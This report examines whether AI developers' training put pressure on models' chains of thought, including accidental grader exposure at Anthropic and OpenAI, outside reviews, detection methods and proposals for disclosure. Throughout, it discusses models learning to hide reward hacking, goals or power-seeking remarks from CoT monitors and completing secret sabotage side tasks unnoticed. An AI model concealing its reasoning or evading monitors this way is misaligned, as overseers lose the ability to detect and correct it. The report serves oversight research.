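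To build GLM-4.5, Zhipu AI trained three expert models from the same base and then distilled them into a single model. One expert was for reasoning, one for general chat and one for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Each could have had different graders, and Zhipu doesn't clearly say for any of the three whether the graders evaluated the chain of thought. This matters most for monitoring the agent expert, since an agent can do more damage than a model that solves mathematics problems. If training put pressure on that expert's reasoning, distillation could have passed the effects to the final model.

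Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 is a marginal case because it wasn't a reasoning model in the usual sense. Moonshot first fine-tuned it on helpful, harmless and honest examples, then gave it some training in reasoning but penalised length so heavily that it wrote a paragraph at most. Finally, Moonshot applied RL with feedback from another model, which may or may not have been given the reasoning. The length penalty alone counts as direct pressure on the chain of thought.

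Nvidia's disclosure about Llama Nemotron has a similar gap. Nvidia built it from Meta's Llama models, fine-tuned it on long CoTs, and applied RL first for accuracy and format and then for human preferences. Nvidia doesn't make clear whether the reward model in the last step saw the CoT. Nvidia chose that reward model, so even a clear answer would reveal nothing about Meta's training.

Most of these recipes put preference training after reasoning training. By then, the model has learned to think at length, and a grader that can see the CoT starts scoring habits the model developed when only its answers were scored. No one has tested whether this does more harm than the reverse order, but it makes the missing detail about the last stage more important than its place in the papers would suggest.

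### How far do the 2025 recipes reach?

These training recipes go out of date quickly. MiniMax had replaced M1 with M2 before the end of 2025. When DeepSeek described its V3.2 model that December, it listed a language reward and a length penalty for reasoning and agent tasks, and a reward model for general tasks. It had evidently kept the language reward from R1 and added pressure on length. The list doesn't show whether the reward model still saw the CoT, as R1's harmlessness grader had. The older papers can help a reader decide what to ask about a 2026 model, but the company may no longer train in the way they describe.

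The recipes also suggest what companies that publish less might be doing. In 2025, open-weight developers commonly fine-tuned on selected reasoning and used some incentive for readability, and there is no obvious reason why closed developers would find these methods less useful. A company that denies penalising bad thoughts could still be using both.

A training recipe is harder to misread than a denial because it names the graders and sometimes lists what each one received, so readers don't have to interpret a phrase like "direct pressure". But a recipe describes the training as the developer designed it. If a bug had passed CoTs to R1's helpfulness grader, DeepSeek's paper would read the same unless DeepSeek had found the bug before publication. Anthropic and OpenAI had accidents of this kind, and discovered them only by checking what their graders had received.

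## Have the statements proved accurate?

The statements have not always been accurate. In at least four cases, training at Anthropic or OpenAI put more pressure on chains of thought, or showed more of them to graders, than the company's staff had believed or intended. Nothing published about these cases suggests that anyone lied. Staff described the training they thought they had set up, which differed from the training that ran.

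### Claude Opus 4

In the summer of 2025, METR reviewed a pilot sabotage risk report that Anthropic had drafted about Claude Opus 4. METR began with an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5, but this time it published the questions. One item asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had directly optimised the CoT to be "legible, understandable, or approved by humans". Another concerned negative rewards for CoTs that contained reasoning about scheming, deception or reward hacking. These items cover much more than OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5, because they include rewards for presentable reasoning as well as penalties for bad thoughts.

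Anthropic's answers are confidential, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how one of them changed. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure on the CoT had been negligible. When METR asked for details about its extent, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

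In the final version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had "likely disincentivized" Opus 4 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It also acknowledged "internal miscommunications" that had become clear only because of METR's questions. Anthropic had no strict policy against such training, but its first answer to METR about what it had done was inaccurate.

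As a second check, METR tried interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Such interviews can reveal that a company is telling outsiders something its staff know to be false, but they are much less likely to catch an honest mistake, since the employee may share it. METR's request for details worked better because it led someone at Anthropic to check.

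The correction weakened some of Anthropic's arguments about Opus 4. Anthropic had reasoned that if the model had a deceptive motive, signs of it would have appeared somewhere in its reasoning. METR called this a significant issue, because training might have taught the model to keep those signs out of its reasoning. Anthropic had also observed that mentions of reward hacking in the CoT declined at the same rate as reward hacks in the code, and took this as evidence that the model wasn't merely learning to hide them. METR replied that it isn't obvious which of the two should decline faster in a model that is learning to hide its hacks.

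METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, mostly because the model wasn't capable enough to do much damage. Some evidence also suggests that the pressure hadn't made Opus 4 secretive in general. In SHADE-Arena, the sabotage test, it could not avoid mentioning its secret side task when it reasoned first. But that task came from its instructions, and the model might still have learned not to volunteer harmful thoughts of its own.

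Anthropic's system cards have been vaguer about this episode than its risk report. In the Haiku 4.5 card, published the same month, Anthropic said only that training for earlier models "could in principle" have penalised unwanted content in the reasoning. It repeated that phrase in the Claude Opus 4.6 card in February 2026, four months after admitting that such pressure had existed. Someone who read only the cards could easily miss that earlier models had been trained under this pressure.

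### Two errors in the training of Opus 4.6

By the time it trained Opus 4.6, Anthropic was trying to keep RL from directly influencing the reasoning. But it disclosed in the card that a technical error had factored the CoT into the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. A disproportionate number of them occurred late in training.

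This is a tiny share, but the error could matter more in episodes like these. If a user asks for a report on how to smuggle weapons, a grader that can read the CoT could easily mark down a model for working through the details before refusing. A model trained on such scores might learn to think less about the details, or only to write less about them. Pressure near the end of training is also diluted less, because less training follows it. Redwood Research thought that even this error could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour.

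A few days after releasing the card, Anthropic published its sabotage risk report on the same model. In the report, Anthropic denied using any training that would directly reward its models for making their reasoning look a particular way. A footnote to that sentence mentions fine-tuning on older models' transcripts but not the technical error. One could defend the denial on the grounds that an accident isn't a training method, but it was still unqualified on a point that Anthropic had already qualified in the card.

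Anthropic disclosed the larger problem in April, in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A second technical error had exposed the CoT to reward code in about 8% of that model's RL episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments (task set-ups together with their graders). The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The report repeated the February sentence with the word "generally" added.

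Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, although Redwood Research later applied it to all three models. If the share was similar for Opus 4.6, the figure in the February card was too low by a factor of at least 800. This is the clearest case so far of a published statement that left out most of the exposure. The February figure may well have been accurate for the error Anthropic knew about, but readers couldn't tell that it covered only one of two errors.

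Redwood Research's main criticism was that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the first error. Anthropic did check its environments before training Mythos Preview. It says it looked for reward hacks and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward, and fixed numerous problems as a result, but didn't catch every bad environment in time. A check for those problems could miss a grader receiving text it shouldn't.

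Redwood Research, which admitted that it was speculating wildly, guessed that many groups were probably building environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was directly responsible for making sure they all avoided it. It estimated that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood Research also said that protecting the CoT had not been a top priority because Anthropic's safety argument didn't rely much on it, and that it didn't consider the incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work.

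Between the two disclosures, METR conducted an outside review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, published as *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR saw an unredacted version of the report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It learned privately that a scan for environments that might encourage power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of them, although staff had done a basic manual review of the ones it missed. It also learned that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems, which slightly raised its expectation that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. The exposure error was in the training rather than in an experiment, but METR's inference was sensible, because small errors in the parts of a process that outsiders can see are evidence about the rest of it.

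### Did the larger error do any harm?

The error may have had no effect in many of the episodes. Some readers of the disclosure argued that the CoT would not have affected the reward, because such tasks are scored on whether the model completed them. But Anthropic says that the reward code included preference models in some cases, and that this would have applied "some supervision" to the CoT. A preference model scores responses by how good they seem, so it could easily give a lower score to an attempt whose CoT admits to guessing or taking a shortcut. Anthropic does not say how much of the 8% involved such models.

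Anthropic thinks the error plausibly had some effect on Mythos Preview's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The sabotage tests show a change in that direction, but not its cause. In SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.5 mentioned its secret side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic reported this in February and suggested two possible reasons: fine-tuning on earlier models' reasoning, and the model's habit of sometimes thinking aloud in its answers, where graders can see it. The second error is another possible reason, which Anthropic didn't mention then.

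There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. Anthropic told METR that the methodological problems probably led the card to overstate Opus 4.6's performance on SHADE-Arena. Mythos Preview completed side tasks unnoticed in about 3.8% of runs with long CoTs, compared with roughly none for earlier models, but it was also more capable. Isolating the error's effect would require training the same model again without it.

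Redwood Research expects training against the chain of thought to mainly change what a model writes when it doesn't need to, rather than how much it can work out without writing. If so, the model would still write out its reasoning for a long and difficult plan, but it would stop making passing remarks, such as that it suspects a test or dislikes its instructions. Those remarks help people find out what a model is like.

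### What OpenAI found in May 2026

In its review of the Anthropic incidents, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. This was reasonable, because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that OpenAI staff were working hard to avoid training on the CoT. Soon afterwards, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the CoTs of several of its released models during RL. Models can evidently still describe their intent to misbehave after graders have seen some of their CoTs, so frank reasoning is poor evidence about whether graders saw the CoT.

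According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of the disclosure, OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects training on CoTs and running it on past training runs. The grader in question had scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models. It is unclear whether that is a share of all the model's RL or of only one portion. In March, OpenAI had described its "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to CoTs. OpenAI may well have meant this, but it had not yet discovered that its training departed from the policy.

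OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, mainly for two reasons. It found no easily measured difference between the scores given by graders that could see the CoT and those given by graders that could not, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

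Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed. He wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the concern he would otherwise have felt about deploying these models after learning of the exposure. For example, if the news alone had raised someone's estimate of the risk from 1% to 1.5%, OpenAI's evidence would bring it down to 1.1%. He still worried about effects too rare for either line of evidence to detect. He thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure had taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other alarming things.

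### How a rare effect could go unnoticed

Redwood Research gives an example of what such an effect might look like. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scored, and that the grader lowered the reward in those episodes and no others. Their share of all episodes would be:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

That is 15 episodes in a million. The review misprints the result as 1.5e-4, or 0.00015, which is ten times too large. The larger figure would be right if the model mentioned the goal in 1% of the affected episodes, and a footnote in the review uses 1% in a related calculation.

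A comparison of graders would probably miss this, since their scores would be identical in 999 of every 1,000 affected episodes. The monitorability score would probably miss it too, because it covers things like cheating or the influence of a hint. The model in this example would still reason about those as before and would only have stopped mentioning its goal.

Fifteen in a million can still be a lot of tokens, because frontier training runs are very large. Redwood Research guesses that this run might have used ten trillion tokens, which would make the share in the example 150 million tokens. OpenAI treats the scale of its RL as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't replace the guess with the actual figure.

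To judge whether pressure this weak could change a model, Redwood Research assumes that the effect is proportional to the pressure. If the CoT accounts for a ten-thousandth as much variation in the reward as everything else combined, then 100 million episodes would change the CoT about as much as 10,000 episodes in which the reward depended on the CoT alone. The simplest theory of how these models learn predicts this, at least for small training steps, and Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against it. If so, even a frontier run in which the pressure is heavily diluted could put more total pressure on the CoT than almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure does damage. The misprint makes the example look worse than it is, but the 1% case can support this broader argument instead.

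OpenAI ran several experiments in which it deliberately graded CoTs, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties it measured didn't change much. Redwood Research found this compelling for those properties, including how confident the CoT sounded. But training may change some habits much faster than others, and OpenAI had not tested whether grading makes a model stop mentioning bad goals. If a model mentions them in only one episode in a thousand, a small amount of training may be enough to stop it from doing so.

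The harm in the example is also somewhat limited. A monitor would probably still catch the model planning a damaging action, because the training penalised only statements about goals. But OpenAI would lose the warning that the model had such a goal. Later models could also learn not to state such goals if OpenAI fine-tuned them on this model's outputs. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they considered the example unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough of the episodes to know that it is unlikely.

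The reviewer found OpenAI's argument very reasonable if he assumed the best about whatever the company had left out, and "absolutely not convincing" if he assumed it was reporting selectively. He struggled to evaluate key claims in the first draft because it lacked crucial information, and OpenAI added answers to his most important questions before publishing. As with METR and Opus 4, the public account became more accurate because an outsider asked for details. He also thought activists and company staff shouldn't focus too narrowly on accidents like this one, since inherited habits and spillover from training on outputs could easily matter more.

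### Sampling what the graders received

The simplest check is to pick some episodes at random, look at the exact text that the grader received in each, and see whether it includes the CoT. If the error affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n random samples all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Redwood Research suggested 100 samples. The table applies the formula to the shares disclosed for three of the errors.

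| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 22% | About 200 |
| 0.01% (first Opus 4.6 error) | 99% | About 30,000 |

Someone could have found the largest error in an afternoon. A check of this size would almost certainly have missed the smallest, and even 30,000 samples might not have been enough, because its true share was below 0.01%. Even if 100 random samples contain no CoTs, one can be 95% confident only that the share is below about 3%, which allows for nearly 300,000 exposures in a run of ten million episodes.

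Random sampling is a poor way to look for rare errors of this kind, though, because they tend to cluster. Both errors in Opus 4.6 were confined to particular kinds of task. If a bug affects every episode in an environment, inspecting one episode from each environment will find it, however rarely that environment comes up in training. Redwood Research also suggests looking especially closely at influential stages, such as the end of training. A program can easily check 30,000 episodes by searching the grader's input for passages from the CoT, so a person doesn't have to read them all.

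There are practical obstacles to inspecting grader inputs. Redwood Research points out that a company may not have a representative sample of its new environments to inspect before it has trained any production model with them. But sampling the inputs for Opus 4.6 could still have protected Mythos Preview. The inspector also has to know that the grader isn't supposed to see the CoT, and not everyone at Anthropic could be expected to know that in mid-2025.

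### Altering the reasoning to see whether the score moves

Sampling can show that a grader received the CoT, but not whether the CoT affected its scores. To test that, a developer can change only the CoT in stored episodes and have the grader score them again. If the grader is a language model, the comparison has to allow for inconsistency in its scoring.

Redwood Research asked for the average difference between the rewards given with and without access to the CoT, as a fraction of the normal variation in reward, because counting how often the two rewards differ would mix harmless noise with the effect that matters. Noise raises rewards about as often as it lowers them, so the model learns very little from it over many episodes, but it does learn from a small shift that always goes in the same direction.

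Suppose a grader uses a ten-point scale and its scores for the same episode typically vary by about one point. If the developer alters the CoTs of 10,000 episodes, the noise in the average score difference shrinks to about 0.014 points, so a consistent shift of 0.05 would be easy to detect. Counting disagreements between graders would probably never reveal a shift that small.

The average would still not reveal the rare effect in Redwood Research's example, because a penalty of three points in one episode in a thousand moves it by only 0.003. To look for such an effect, the developer can insert a mention of a bad goal into a few hundred ordinary CoTs, leave the answers unchanged, and see whether the scores fall. The main weakness of this version is that the inserted remark may not fit the rest of the episode, so the grader might be reacting to the contradiction rather than to the goal. Varying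 the wording would help, as would inserting harmless but equally out-of-place remarks for comparison.

If the scores fall, the developer has learned that the grader penalises such remarks and would then need to search the training data to find out how often the model made them.

### What a sincere denial is worth

Anthropic's 2025 denials about Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 have held up so far. Anthropic did not list those models among the ones affected by its larger error. This suggests that it checked its older training runs for that error, though there could be a different error that nobody has found.

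A company's sincere statement that it does not train on chains of thought is good evidence of what it intends. Staff would probably know if their company had deliberately built a grader to punish bad thoughts, and a false denial would be risky because so many people could contradict it. But staff who haven't checked for accidental exposure would deny it whether or not it had occurred, so their denial is almost no evidence that accidents haven't happened.

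Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in three chance that a given training run accidentally exposed some CoTs. A denial from staff who haven't checked doesn't change that estimate. If staff have inspected 100 random grader inputs and found no CoTs, the chance of an error affecting 8% of episodes falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance of an error affecting 0.01% of episodes falls only from 33.3% to 33.1%.

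The public knows about the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies found and disclosed them. A developer that has never reported such an accident may have more careful engineers, or it may not have checked for one.

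## What should a disclosure contain?

After the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, a useful disclosure would have to cover what the developer intended, what happened during training, and how the developer checked. Most proposals so far would have developers report mainly on how well a monitor can oversee the finished model, which is an effect of training, and much less on the graders and filters that may have caused it.

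### The main proposals

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the most direct request in 2025, asking AI companies to disclose whether and how they train against the CoT, in enough detail for outsiders to judge how much to worry about obfuscation. He thought some versions of this training might be harmless and others might do more good than harm, so outsiders would need more than a yes or no. He also wanted companies to face some criticism for leaving the matter out, so that they would have a reason to publish even unflattering facts. A company that considered the details too sensitive could show them to an independent evaluator, which would publish its conclusions.

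Korbak and colleagues, who include Greenblatt, asked developers for less information about training. They recommended that developers work towards standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards along with the methods and limitations, and use the scores in decisions about training and deployment. For example, a developer might go ahead with an architecture whose CoT is hard to monitor, return to an earlier version of a model because monitorability has since dropped, or accept a small loss of monitorability because supervising the reasoning made the model much better behaved. The first of these decisions is the only one they suggested documenting in the system card. A developer could therefore follow all the recommendations and publish a slightly lower score without disclosing that supervising its model's CoT had lowered it.

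The Frontier Model Forum also recommended in January 2026 that developers report monitorability results "as appropriate". It advised them, all else equal, not to train CoTs to "look nice", but didn't ask them to report whether they follow this advice. The advice applies only to training the CoT "for purposes other than producing better outputs and actions". In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI tried to get honest code by penalising a model for stating plans to cheat. Honest code is a better output, so the Forum's wording arguably permits this kind of training, which produced the best-known case of obfuscation.

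The Forum declined to recommend publishing raw CoTs, because publication would give developers a reason to sanitise them. Korbak and colleagues saw the same danger and made no recommendation either way. This worry is reasonable for the text of the CoTs, but it doesn't apply to a list of the graders that received them.

In September 2026, soon after the first reports about GPT-6 Astra's design, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* suggested that developers also report on architecture, using opaque serial depth as the measure. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a CoT. As a rough illustration, if each layer counts as one step, a network with 60 layers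 can take 60 steps before it has to write a token. If it runs through those layers four times first, it can take 240 steps.

Redwood Research wants companies to report roughly how this depth is distributed across all their near-frontier models, perhaps as a multiple of the depth of some open-weight model. "Near-frontier" covers any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. A company can abandon a design more easily at the prototype stage than after years of investment. A company could also report how much a new method improves its models' performance without a CoT, compared with how much it improves their overall performance. An unusually large improvement without a CoT would be a warning sign.

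Two further requests go beyond architecture. Under the first, companies would regularly share their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method, and let outside experts review it. Under the second, they would publish a policy explaining which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is safe to monitor, and how they trade performance against monitorability. The first request could reveal much of what Greenblatt wanted to know in 2025. But it concerns general evidence, so a company could satisfy it without listing which graders saw a particular model's CoT.

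In the same month, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, one of the companies that had given no answer in 2025, published *The case for reasoning transparency* through the DeepMind Institute. According to Davies and Bearman, they call for better measurement of how transparent CoTs are, for commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures, and for more scrutiny of training practices that could encourage opaque reasoning. They would also require a developer that moves away from the CoT to show that monitorability hasn't suffered. Outsiders can't scrutinise a training practice that the developer hasn't described, so if the scrutiny is to come from outside, developers would have to disclose much of what Greenblatt asked for.

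### How Davies and Bearman chose their indicators

Davies and Bearman made the most systematic attempt to decide what developers should report. They say CoT monitoring depends on five conditions. The model must need a CoT for complex reasoning, and the CoT must be readable and reflect the computation the model performed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and must do so better with the CoT than with the model's actions alone.

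They collected 21 candidate indicators and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria: how informative it is, whether a validated method exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it, and how likely developers are to adopt it. The last criterion takes commercial sensitivity into account. The table lists ten of the candidates.

| Candidate | Informative | Method exists | Verifiable | Easy to collect | Likely to be adopted | Total | Chosen |
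|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party access to the CoT | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 22 | Yes |
| Paraphrasing tests for hidden messages | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | Yes |
| Share of harmful behaviour the monitor detects | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 19 | Yes |
| Legibility of the CoT | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 18 | Yes |
| Base architecture | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 17 | Yes |
| How much the CoT helps the monitor | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 16 | Yes |
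| Human or AI feedback on the CoT | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 14 | No |
| Details of RL environments | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 | No |
| Optimization pressure on the CoT | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | No |
| Training aimed at monitorability | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 | No |

Optimization pressure receives the maximum score for informativeness, and Davies and Bearman call it the best-documented cause of obfuscation. It still ranks near the bottom overall because outsiders can't verify it and developers regard their training as secret.

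The totals depend on giving all five criteria equal weight. This makes sense for a list of requests that companies might accept soon, but a request scores lower if companies would resist it, even when the public has good reason to want the answer. Davies and Bearman also acknowledge that they defined only the ends of the scale, and that one author assigned the scores and another reviewed them. They consulted about ten researchers on the top-scoring indicators, but no independent raters scored the list.

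Optimization pressure's low scores for collection and adoption are hard to reconcile with what developers did in 2026. Anthropic twice published the share of episodes with exposed CoTs, and OpenAI built a system to detect such exposure and ran it on past training. Both measured exposure rather than pressure, which is harder to measure, but exposure is much of what a reader would want to know. Suppose "share of episodes in which a grader received the CoT" were a separate candidate and scored 4 on every criterion except verifiability, where it scored 2. Those scores are a guess, but they don't seem generous, and they would total 18, the same as legibility.

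The July 2026 version of the paper requested third-party access to the CoT and four other indicators, but not architecture. The November version added architecture, although it scores well below third-party access for the same condition. Davies and Bearman reason that a model might do much of its thinking outside the CoT, so the mere presence of a CoT could create a false sense of security. The same reasoning seems to apply to training, because a readable CoT also creates a false sense of security if training with a grader has taught the model what to leave out.

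Davies and Bearman's audit covered what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. It gave them full marks only for reporting how much the CoT helps a monitor. A partial mark typically means that the developer covered only one kind of task or one method, published the result in a research paper rather than a system card, or provided summaries instead of raw data.

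The same mark can cover different practices. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all get a partial mark for legibility, although Google rates it much as Davies and Bearman recommend and the other two use their own definitions. Results from companies with full marks aren't comparable either, because the companies test their monitors on different tasks and report different metrics. Davies and Bearman have stronger support for their conclusion that developers could report every item on the list, since at least one company has reported on each. They recommend that evaluators with deeper access repeat the audit.

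### Should developers report the cause or the effect?

People worry that training against the CoT could make a model harder to monitor. If it does, tests of the model ought to show this, and if they show no such effect, the details of the training may not matter much. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online debate about what AI companies should commit to, opens with a version of this argument. (Neuralese is reasoning in a form that people can't read, such as a network's internal states.) The opening post proposes that companies use a model internally only if it can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor noticing, even after the company has tried hard to elicit that ability. Under this rule, companies could train as they liked. If rewards on the CoT make models more open, as supporters of such rewards hope, the tests should confirm it.

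Measuring the effect can also reveal damage from causes that nobody thought to list. Astra became less monitorable even though OpenAI was fairly confident that no significant direct grading pressure was involved, so a disclosure about graders alone would not have revealed the decline. Outsiders with access to a model can also run tests themselves. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a decline that the institute found in its own testing before release, without relying on any developer's account of the training.

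A participant in the debate replied that these tests cover only a few behaviours that people already know to look for. The CoT reveals much about a model that no test captures, so a company that relies on tests alone will overestimate how safe the model is. Redwood Research's example of a model that stops mentioning a rare goal is one such case.

The three types of faithfulness test that Davies and Bearman recommend could also miss that example. A model that never mentions its goal could still acknowledge planted hints, depend on its written reasoning and use ordinary language throughout, and so pass all three.

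Knowing whether graders or filters had access to the CoTs during training also helps readers interpret monitoring results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether companies' training just taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report. Monitoring results have the same problem. Suppose a CoT monitor flags 30 of every 100,000 episodes for cheating in one model and 10 in its successor. If no grader or filter had access to the CoTs, this is fairly good evidence that the new model cheats less, but if a grader penalised CoTs that mentioned cheating, the new model may only write about it less. In Google's small experiment, the model used fewer words related to hacking while signs of actual hacking became more common.

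A report on the cause also has a weakness, because nobody knows how much damage a given amount of pressure does. Korbak and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2025, and it largely still is. A reader who learns that a grader saw the CoT in 2% of episodes can't work out how much less the model now reveals. Some pressure may even help, as it did in Anwar and Bakker's experiments.

It makes sense to request both a description of the training and measurements of the finished model. A good measurement is probably more useful than any description of the training for common misbehaviour such as cheating on tests, but a description may be all outsiders can get for behaviour that is rare or that nobody has thought to test for.

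The two kinds of information also become available at different times. Redwood Research notes that developers can work out one version of opaque serial depth before training, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use, whereas there is no agreed way to quantify monitorability. A developer could likewise list its planned graders, and what each is supposed to receive, before training, but it could report accidents and test results only afterwards.

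### A disclosure for an invented model

A disclosure that combines these proposals could be organised by training stage. For each stage, the developer would list what received the CoT, for what purpose and in what share of cases, and what had changed since the previous model. It would also give a monitorability score for the end of the stage and describe how it looked for errors and what it found. METR's 2025 assurance checklists, including the one OpenAI answered for GPT-5, had companies confirm some of these facts. Reporting these shares and the methods used to find errors would let readers see how the developer knows its answers are true.

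The table fills in the first part for a model called Heron 2. The model, the company and all the figures are invented. The monitorability score is OpenAI's g-mean², measured on the same tests each time.

| Stage | What received the CoT | Purpose | Share | Change since Heron 1 | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: 400,000 candidate examples written by Heron 1 | A filter model | Discard unreadable CoTs (15,000) and CoTs with plans to deceive (9,000) | All read, 6% discarded | The filter for plans to deceive is new | 0.72 |
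| RL on coding and mathematics: 7 million episodes | A program that counts tokens | Shorten the reasoning | 2 million episodes (29%) | The length penalty is twice as large | 0.65 |
| RL on general requests: 2.5 million episodes | A preference model, because of a bug | None | 50,000 episodes (2%) | Unknown, because nobody has checked Heron 1 | 0.65 |
| RL on safety requests: 500,000 episodes | Nothing found | None | 0 | Heron 1's safety grader read the CoT by design | 0.66 |

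In the second part, the company explains how it found the bug. For each of the 10 million episodes of RL, a program compared the text that each grader received with the CoT and flagged any shared passage of 20 words or more. Staff then set aside cases where the answer had only repeated the reasoning. The company adds that this search would miss a grader that received only a summary of the CoT. The bug affected 3 of 140 environments, all used near the end of the third stage.

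Staff also tested whether the bug changed any rewards. They rescored 5,000 of the affected episodes without the CoT, and the average reward changed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.03. They then inserted a remark about wanting more power into 300 of the CoTs. This lowered the preference model's scores by 0.4 points out of ten more than inserting a harmless remark that was equally out of place. A search found similar remarks by Heron 2 itself in 20 of the 50,000 affected episodes.

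The company could have published one sentence instead: "No reward in Heron 2's training was designed to depend on the content of its reasoning." This would be true, because the filter isn't a reward, the length penalty doesn't depend on content, and the bug was unintentional.

Readers of that sentence would not learn that the company had removed from the fine-tuning data 9,000 examples that contained plans to deceive. If the system card also reported that Heron 2's CoTs mention deception much less often than Heron 1's, readers would probably conclude that Heron 2 was more honest. With the full disclosure, they would know to look for evidence from the model's actions as well.

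They would also miss the possible effect of Heron 1's training on Heron 2. A grader that could see Heron 1's CoTs scored its responses to safety requests, and Heron 1 then wrote the examples that taught Heron 2 to reason. The fourth row appears to show no problem if one considers only Heron 2's own RL, but the first row shows how Heron 1's training might still have affected Heron 2.

Judging by the scores, monitorability fell most, from 0.72 to 0.65, during RL on coding and mathematics, where the company had doubled the length penalty. The penalty may have caused the drop, but so may the model's increasing capability. The company could investigate this by training a smaller model with and without the penalty. Some developers mix all their RL tasks together, so they couldn't give a score for each kind of task, but they could still report the score at regular intervals during training.

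The bug looks like the least serious of the problems, although it would probably attract the most attention. It had no measurable effect on the average reward, and the remarks that the preference model might have penalised appeared in only 20 of 10 million episodes. Because of the test with inserted remarks, the company can't rule out an effect, but readers can at least judge how small the exposure was.

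The single sentence would also leave out the evidence in the company's favour, since a company that had searched 10 million grader inputs could publish the same sentence as one that had searched none.

### Vague wording and gaming

Several published statements by OpenAI and Anthropic rely on qualifiers such as "direct", "significant" and "generally". A standard form can avoid most of these by asking developers first to report what each grader or filter received, a fact staff can look up, and then to describe its likely effect. Any claim that an effect was small would need a figure.

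A disclosure shouldn't give a grader's purpose in place of these facts, because a penalty meant to reduce cheating can teach a model to conceal it. Stating the purpose still helps readers judge whether a reward on the CoT conflicts with the reward for the task. That conflict is central to the Google DeepMind framework that Shah and Farquhar mention. A reward for reasoning in English still lets a model write that it plans to cheat, but a penalty for writing about cheating conflicts with the task reward if successful cheats still earn that reward.

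Developers could also leave out relevant training while answering truthfully, by defining the terms narrowly. Some models do part of their thinking in their answers, or in notes they write to themselves between actions. If the form covers only text the developer labels as a CoT, the developer could leave out a grader that penalised a confession in those notes. A broader definition would include anything the model writes while working that isn't part of the finished result. For similar reasons, the form needs a final row for any other process that received CoTs and affected the training, such as staff reading CoTs to decide which environments to repair.

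Accurate percentages can still mislead. The bug in Heron 2's training affected 2% of the episodes in one stage but only 0.5% of all RL episodes, and a company would prefer to publish the smaller figure. OpenAI's figure of 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking is hard to interpret because the total it refers to is unclear. Developers should give the number of affected episodes and the total for each stage, so that readers can work out both percentages. If those numbers would reveal too much about the scale of training, developers could give the two percentages instead. They should also report when in training the exposure occurred, because late exposure may matter more.

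A form can also make omissions easier to interpret. Developers could choose between "yes", "none found", "not checked" and "declined to answer", and would have to describe their search if they chose "none found". Readers of Anthropic's 2025 system cards had to guess which of these a missing statement meant. "Declined to answer" would still be ambiguous, since a company might be protecting a trade secret or its reputation. But readers would know that the company had considered the question.

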